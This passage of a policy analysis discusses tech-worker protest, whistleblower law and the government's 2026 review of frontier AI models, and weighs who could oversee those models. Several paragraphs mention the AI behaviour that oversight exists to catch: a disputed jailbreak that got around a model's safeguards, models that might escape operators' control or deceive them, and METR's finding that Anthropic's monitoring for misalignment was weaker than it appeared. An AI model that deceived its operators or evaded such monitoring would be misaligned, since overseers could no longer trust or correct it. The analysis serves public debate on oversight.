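After the letter failed, some of DeepMind's British employees tried to form a union. In May 2026, 98 percent of the votes in a ballot of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind were for seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with their unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that the wider staff did not vote, although early headlines called the ballot a vote to unionise.

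The members want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want stronger whistleblower protections, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*.

Google declined to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, voluntarily but agreed to talks through the state conciliation service, Acas. Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The vote of all 1,200 or so London staff had yet to be held by 1 December, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*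 (Steinhorn, 2026).

Winning that vote might not give the staff a say over military contracts. When the committee orders recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google used almost the same words when it turned the unions down. Management now argues that bargaining does not cover the choice of contracts and technologies. The unions would therefore have to persuade Google to discuss that choice, or put pressure on it in other ways. The CWU has mentioned "research strikes", in which members would stop working on core products such as Google's Gemini models.

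### What gives staff leverage

A company cannot easily replace people with rare skills, so in principle their threats to leave should influence its decisions. The clearest example is the Google engineers who in 2018 refused to build an air gap, which isolates a system from other networks. But the effect did not last, since by 2026 Google was supplying its models for such isolated networks.

Rare skills also give staff little power unless many of them are willing to act. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so 4,000 signatures represented almost 5 percent of its staff. It had about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so a thousand signatures represent only about half a percent. People who fear for their jobs are also in a poor position to threaten to quit, and in July 2026, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition asking for protection against layoffs, according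 to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

Google has also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says the company shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists afterwards. DeepMind's researchers are probably in a stronger position than most of their colleagues, and Steinhorn reports that the lab has had no layoffs for years. Even their objections did not stop the Pentagon deal, though only a few are known to have left over it.

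The number of rival suppliers has mattered more. If several companies can do the work, a refusal at one only moves the contract to another. Competition also gives managers an argument against employees who object. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say that it would lose business by refusing and the Pentagon would still have the same capabilities. The joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees was a sensible response to this problem, but far too few people signed it to affect the whole industry.

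Staff also need to know how a customer is using their work. In the two cases where a company withdrew, people inside and outside could point to a specific use. The record suggests another condition, which is that the company must be free to leave:

| Case | Was the use known? | Could the company withdraw? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes, when the contract expired | Google left and the program grew |
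| Nimbus, 2024 | Partly | No, the contract barred it from cutting off service | Google fired protesters and kept the contract |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes, through leaks | Yes, its terms banned mass surveillance | Microsoft cut off some services |
| Classified deal, 2026 | No | It could have declined to sign | Google signed |

Four cases cannot prove a rule, and others might fit the pattern less well. Money was also a factor. Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google at first, though its sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to internal emails The Intercept reported in 2018. The 2026 deal involved a much larger market, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that leverage meant making the cost of controversial projects "high enough that they are not worth it". By that measure, staff in 2026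 had a much harder task, because refusing had become expensive for the company as well.

### Whether engineers should decide

Critics of these protests apply the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic to engineers as well. Nobody elected the engineers either, and they lack the government's secret information about threats. A few thousand employees of one company are not a representative group, and some are not even citizens of the country whose armed forces they want to restrict. If they can deny those forces the best technology, they may put soldiers and civilians at risk without having to answer for it.

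Defenders of employees who refuse work usually argue that refusing to do a job is different from setting policy. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google's engineers. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, union members at DeepMind say they want "the ability to step away from work which violates their personal morals". American law has long allowed conscientious objectors to avoid combat even during a draft, so it would be odd to give a civilian engineer less freedom than a conscript.

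This is a convincing defence of individual refusal, but the employees have usually asked for more. The 2018 letter demanded a permanent company-wide ban, and the 2026 letter demanded that Google reject all classified work, including work that other employees may be proud to do. A company is free to adopt such a ban, but staff who demand one are trying to influence what the military can buy, so the objection has some merit. It would be much stronger if they organised a boycott across every capable supplier, because the government would then have no alternative.

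Employee protests can also inform voters. Google had not told the public about its work on Maven, and employees' complaints turned a minor contract into a national debate. Elected officials could still continue the program, but they had to defend it in public.

### The channels open to Snowden

Refusing to take part does not alert anyone outside the company unless the employee also explains why. If Edward Snowden had resigned quietly in 2013, the phone-records program would have continued. People still dispute whether he could have reported it through official channels.

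Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, an NSA contractor. A 1998 law allowed contractors as well as employees to take an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to an inspector general, who had 14 days to judge whether it was credible. The agency's head then had seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law did not protect people who used this route from retaliation. A 2012 presidential directive protected employees but did not clearly cover contractors.

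President Obama argued in August 2013 that Snowden had other ways to raise his concerns. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported finding no evidence that he had taken them to any oversight official. The NSA released one email, in which he asked its lawyers whether presidential orders could override laws. Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten officials, none of whom took them further.

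He also had reason to doubt the official reporting channels. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, had cooperated with a Pentagon inspector general's inquiry into the agency's waste of money and neglect of privacy protections. The FBI later searched Drake's house, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept. The following year they dropped the Espionage Act charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence.

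An internal complaint from Snowden would probably not have ended the phone-records program, even if it had received a fair hearing. The 1998 whistleblower law did not cover "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and the FISA court had approved the program many times. The NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, said in 2014 that his office could have explained Snowden's "misperceptions" to him. The complaint might then have gone to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members, including Ron Wyden, already knew about the program and could not discuss it in public.

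The weakness of the official channels is a good argument for a leak about the phone records. But Snowden also copied a great many documents on spying abroad that had little to do with Americans' privacy, and weak channels are a poor reason for taking those.

### Protection for staff at AI companies

Congress, California and the European Union have each considered whistleblowers at AI companies. Before these efforts, staff mostly relied on general laws against retaliation, which usually protect employees only if they report a breach of the law. That is a problem in AI because a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids.

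In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. They could report to their managers, regulators or Congress. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, where they could win their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. They could not sign away these rights in a confidentiality agreement.

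California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on weaker general protections.

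The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee worried about a legal military use of a model therefore gets little help from it, however serious the consequences.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act, and people can report them anonymously online to the European Commission's AI Office. But the AI Act exempts purely military and national-security systems, so their use cannot breach it. The directive also leaves the protection of classified information to national law.

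DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU. British law protects workers who report crimes, dangers and certain other kinds of wrongdoing, and it voids any contract term that forbids such reports, but it does not cover ordinary criticism. DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff for life from disparaging the company, and Liguori broke that rule when she spoke publicly about its military work. Breese reported that in November 2026 a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. According to Steinhorn, the company is also looking at changing existing contracts. These steps may help opponents of military AI more than a whistleblower law would, because most of what they object to is legal.

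### What remains uncovered in classified work

An employee's report would be most useful in classified work, because neither the public nor most of the company can see how the customer uses the model. Employees also have the fewest choices there. Congress did not protect intelligence contractors from retaliation until January 2018, in the law that renewed Section 702. They can report violations of law, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public, but only to approved recipients such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees. The president, rather than a court, is responsible for enforcing the protection.

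In the earlier example of a search for phones near a protest, suppose an engineer with a security clearance sees the request. The agency bought the location data and its lawyers approved the search, so the engineer cannot easily report it as a violation of law. Reporting it as an abuse of authority might work, but the engineer would be risking a clearance, and with it a career, on how an official interprets that phrase. Telling a journalist instead could be a crime.

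The official who received the report might also lack independence. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A president has less control over the congressional committees, but their members would face the same secrecy rules that silenced Wyden.

Congress could close part of this gap by protecting cleared staff who tell its intelligence committees about a significant new use of AI, whether or not they think it is illegal. The engineer could then report the search without first having to show that it broke the law. Members of Congress would learn about it in time to decide whether to allow it. Before voters could take part in that decision, Congress would need a way to declassify the basic facts.

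## Who can be trusted to oversee frontier models

US armed forces and intelligence agencies run frontier models on classified networks. Since June 2026, the government has also supervised the companies that develop these models. Officials ask to examine the most capable new models before release, and they have forced one company to withdraw two of them. Somebody has to check how officials use this supervisory power too.

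It is difficult to judge who can be trusted to oversee frontier models now because the administration has not published its rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that are still unknown, including which models the rules cover, who may read the rules, and whether a company can still share a model with foreign governments.

### One agency in both roles

Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. A supervisor should ask how much damage criminals could do with it and whether its safeguards work. If the supervisor is an agency that breaks into foreign networks, it may also want to delay the release so that it can exploit the holes before anyone repairs them. It may go easy on a company whose help it needs, or be hard on one that has refused its contract terms. Officials could do any of this in good faith, because people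 who believe in their agency's mission easily mistake its needs for the public's.

The scandals exposed simpler versions of the same conflict. NSA officials approved the NSA's own searches of phone records. In September 2013 the New York Times, citing Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA had also planted a weakness in a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, had published the method as safe. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it.

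That December, President Obama's review group recommended moving the NSA staff who protect American systems into a separate agency, away from their colleagues who break into foreign systems. In 2016, the NSA merged the two groups instead.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works roughly like this:

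1. The NSA and other agencies design a classified test of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early.
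4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside organisations get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies worried such a long period would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests.

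The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, and the May draft did not include even that. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

Another weakness is that the test covers only hacking. A model might stay below the threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or tended to escape its operators' control.

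The order also states that it does not create a compulsory licence for new models. Just Security argued that the president could not have created one alone, because he would have needed a new law or an existing statute that authorised it, and the order cites no such statute.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Mythos and Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Under that law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models offline for Americans too, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. The models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America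 Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a British analysis, gives two reasons for the decision. Officials were concerned about technology essential to national security, and they disagreed with Anthropic about an apparent "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards that an adversary might exploit.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

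Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the voluntary process had become compulsory. A company that has seen a competitor lose its newest product for 18 days will hesitate to refuse a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

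It is harder to say whether the government was also punishing Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was, because the Pentagon was already fighting the company over limits on military use. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against this, since OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and still had to delay a release. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and it lost all its customers while OpenAI kept some. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell a sound safety decision from retaliation without the evidence about the jailbreak, and most of Congress could not either.

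Companies have fewer grounds to challenge export control decisions in court than they have for most federal agency decisions. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, although a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution.

### Rules that only the companies can read

The order gave officials 60 days to write the voluntary framework. They finished it in early August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Developers can submit closed models, which outsiders cannot download, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models once a company has released them. Only participating companies can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House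 AI Rulebook*. The participating companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration with questions on 3 August. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, criticizes officials for never asking the public for comments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

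Semafor contrasts this with drug approval and car testing, which governments do not conduct under secret rules. Its writer also suggests a milder explanation, that officials have little to hide because they have hardly worked out how to test these models. That was plausible in August but became less so as months passed, and an unfinished method is a reason to invite criticism from people who might improve it.

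Secrecy also hides what the government can do with its access to a model. The order says that access comes with conditions on confidentiality and use, but outsiders do not know whether those conditions stop the NSA from using a model in its own operations during the 30 days, or how officials choose the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published rules would not prevent it.

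Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the exact hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and criminals could learn what the government fears most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or ability that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review. The government could also publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, since none of that would help an attacker.

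### A task force under the intelligence director

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

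The following Sunday, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. Those studies would cover dangers that the June order leaves out. The task force has also told companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

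The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the promises remain voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The task force's leaders hold both roles. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees agencies that use AI to analyse intercepted messages. One of its vice-chairmen, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's side of the contract dispute with Anthropic and now helps to supervise the safety of the company, which he has described as a risk to the military.

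Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, told Senate leaders that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted audits to be compulsory as well as independent. Under the accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is the usual problem with private auditing.

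### Testing bodies outside the intelligence agencies

The Commerce Department already has a body with relevant expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published some evaluations, including one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. It has no power of its own to block a release, and the June order does not mention it.

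OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company's plan would also turn several state laws, including California's SB 53, into a national standard and prevent states from making their own. Giving CAISI this role would separate testing from spying. Replacing state rules with a national standard would benefit OpenAI, which would have only one set of rules to follow, and would remove state legislators as a check if the federal supervisor became weak.

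CAISI is not fully neutral either. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose officials want American AI companies to win customers abroad and which imposed the export controls in June. CAISI's testers might feel pressure to go easy on American models and be harsh on Chinese ones.

Britain created its own institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science department, employs specialists in testing advanced models, and publishes much of its research and some of its testing software. It works with defence and intelligence experts but does not run surveillance. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own, so a minister could reorganise it, and it relies on companies to provide access, which they could refuse.

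For Americans, the British institute has the advantage of belonging to a different government, so its testers have no reason to protect the Pentagon's plans or punish its opponents. But the institute can test American companies' models only if Washington lets the companies share them, and Conner could not find out whether the secret framework allows this. London-based RUSI worries that decisions about who may use these models are increasingly being made outside open politics.

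### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

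OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. That gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic has over METR's six staff, since a delay of a few weeks could postpone a finding until after the release of the model it concerns.

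Close access can change an evaluator's conclusions. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Readers of the public version could not have known this, and METR could publish its judgment without revealing the examples.

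METR's staff have less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. Bank examiners work for the government under a law that requires the bank to admit them, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. They can embarrass the company, which may be enough to influence it while its reputation for safety is valuable, but they cannot stop a release.

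They also check only the developer. Like Anthropic itself, they cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude on a classified network.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, describes that difficulty in *The Double Black Box* (2025) as one box inside another. The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its makers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around the agency that uses it.

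Overseers can still examine a system that is only secret or only opaque. The phone-records program was secret but simple, so members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could read the files and follow every step of a search. A public chatbot is opaque, but millions of people can try it and report its mistakes. When an agency uses an opaque model in a secret program, few people have both the access and the skill to test it. Even the officials who rely on it may not know why it flagged a particular person. That makes it harder to establish whether they acted lawfully and competently, learn their reasons, or hold anyone responsible for an error.

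In a 2023 Lawfare essay, Deeks looked to the law on covert action as a possible template. Before the CIA can run a covert operation, the president has to approve it in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for the riskiest uses of AI would ensure that an elected official took responsibility and that some legislators knew. It would slightly reduce government secrecy but leave the models' workings opaque, since a senator who learns that a model exists still cannot tell how often it is wrong.

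One objection to Deeks's argument is that overseers can measure a model's errors without needing to understand its reasoning. The police audits in Los Angeles and Chicago support this, which is a good reason to be less pessimistic about overseeing models whose reasoning is opaque. But the inspectors there had access to the records, so the objection makes it more urgent to give skilled testers access to what agencies keep secret.

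The June order also puts supervision behind government secrecy. The NSA applies a secret test to an opaque model, need not publish its conclusion, and may later use the same model in secret operations.

### The case for intelligence agencies as evaluators

Governments have strong practical reasons to involve the NSA and similar agencies. To judge whether a model could help an enemy attack a power grid, a tester has to know how enemies attack power grids, and much of that knowledge is classified. NSA staff have the clearances and have studied the attackers for years. A civilian tester without that information might pass a dangerous model or raise the alarm about an attack method that competent hackers already know.

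A proposal from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, would make the government formally responsible for authoritative assessments of what the worst people and governments could do with AI. A company may understand its own model better than anyone, but it does not know what Chinese or Russian intelligence officers are trying to do with it.

Security is another reason to involve intelligence agencies. Thieves would want a model that can break into banks, and every organisation that holds a copy gives them another place to steal it from. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat protecting AI laboratories as a national security duty rather than leave it to each business. Intelligence agencies have secure sites and isolated networks where testers can run a model without exposing it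 to theft.

These agencies also already exist, whereas a new regulator would have to find offices, obtain security clearances for its staff and compete with AI companies for specialists, while models improve every few months. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark is a firmer foundation than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, because any compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

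### The case against

Most of these arguments show that the agencies should take part in testing, not that they should make the final decision. An NSA expert can design a hacking test, run it at a secure site, and give the results to someone else to judge. Courts use police laboratories in a similar way, with a scientist examining the fingerprints and a judge or jury returning the verdict.

The objection to letting the NSA decide is that it may want to use the models it reviews, which could bias it toward delay as easily as toward approval. A rule against using a model during its review would help, but the agency would still have an interest in what happens afterwards.

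The NSA has a poor record of checking itself, as the alert list and upstream collection showed, and those cases involved fairly ordinary databases. An agency could make similar mistakes about a model that nobody fully understands, and under the present framework no court or board would review the agency's description of it.

People abroad already associate the NSA with surveillance, and may reasonably wonder what else it does with a model during a safety review. If the NSA clears a model as safe, many of them will not be reassured, even if the test was good. A civilian body that published its reasons would have a better chance of convincing them.

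Finally, oversight requires more than expertise in hacking. It also needs biologists to assess biological risks, and researchers who study model behavior to assess the danger that a model might deceive its operators. Some of the best researchers on model behavior work at METR, the British institute, or the companies.

### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to choose from, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

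| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
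| Distinctive feature | The fewest detailed requirements | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into law. This would help companies, which would know what they had to do, and courts, which would have a statute to apply. It would also make permanent a power that now depends on one administration's use of export controls, much as Britain's Investigatory Powers Act did for bulk collection.

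The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. CAISI could require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban research that AI conducts entirely by itself. Maloy's support also makes it the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Hashim and colleagues consider its timetable the largest problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin, which means mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

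For a year and a half under that sequence, a political appointee could stop a model without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision, a risk the sponsors may not intend. The events of June 2026 are a fair guide to how that might look. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the secretary to publish reasons within a few days and letting a court review them quickly.

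The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules on audits, transparency and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, who led that version, has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

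Companies that accept supervision in principle may still prefer a supervisor with little power. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model.

All three bills in Congress are mainly about developers. A Commerce regulator could establish that a model is safe enough to sell, but no one would learn from that finding how the NSA uses the model after buying it.

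### Six tests for a supervisor

The failures of earlier overseers suggest six questions to ask about any new one:

- Can it see secret information, including test results that a company or agency would rather hide?
- Can its members keep their posts if they annoy the people they examine?
- Does it have to publish what it finds?
- Can it stop a release or a use?
- Does it have the technical skill to notice a false or mistaken description?
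- Is it separate from the agencies that use the models?

The PCLOB did well on the first question and badly on the second. The FISA court had secure judges and the power to refuse, but it could not check the NSA's description of upstream collection. A supervisor can therefore be strong in several respects and fail because of one. On the evidence so far, the arrangements of late 2026 rate roughly as follows:

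| | Access to secrets | Secure tenure | Duty to publish | Power to stop | Technical skill | Separation from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good on hacking | Poor |
| CAISI | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial |
| Evaluators inside companies | Good on the company, poor on the state | Poor | Partial | Poor | Good | Good |
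| Auditors under the accord | Up to the company | Poor | Poor | Poor | Depends on the firm | Partial |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | Partial | Poor | Depends on the final text | Good | Depends on the testers | Partial |
| SAFE AI Act | Good on the company | Poor | Depends on the final text | Good | Depends on hiring | Partial |

The NSA gets a partial rating for its ability to stop a model because its findings could lead the Commerce Department to act, although the June order gives the NSA no power to stop one itself. CAISI and the British institute both publish, but they rate poorly on publication because nothing obliges them to publish awkward results.

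Insecure tenure is the greatest weakness of every potential overseer. The president can replace the NSA's director and the commerce secretary at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress may be unable to protect the head of a new executive regulator. Private evaluators are insecure for a different reason, because the company can decline to renew their access. Congress could place some reviewers in an office of its own. It could also require developers to admit qualified evaluators and forbid them to end an evaluator's access because of a critical report.

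No single body is likely to do well on all six tests, since some of them conflict. The people who know the most about classified matters tend to work for the agencies that use the models, and the most independent testers tend to lack clearances. Dividing the work would make more sense. The NSA could run the classified hacking tests, and specialists at CAISI or outside groups could examine other dangers. A civilian regulator with cleared staff could then decide whether to block a model, and publish its reasons. A separate reviewer, answering to Congress, would have to examine models on classified networks and test how agencies use them.

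This division would be slower than a single order from the Commerce Department, and the agencies would resist giving a civilian body their evidence. Under it, NSA experts could still have warned about the jailbreak in June 2026, and the government could still have suspended Fable the same day. But someone with no stake in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would have had to review the evidence and explain within days why two models had to go offline worldwide.
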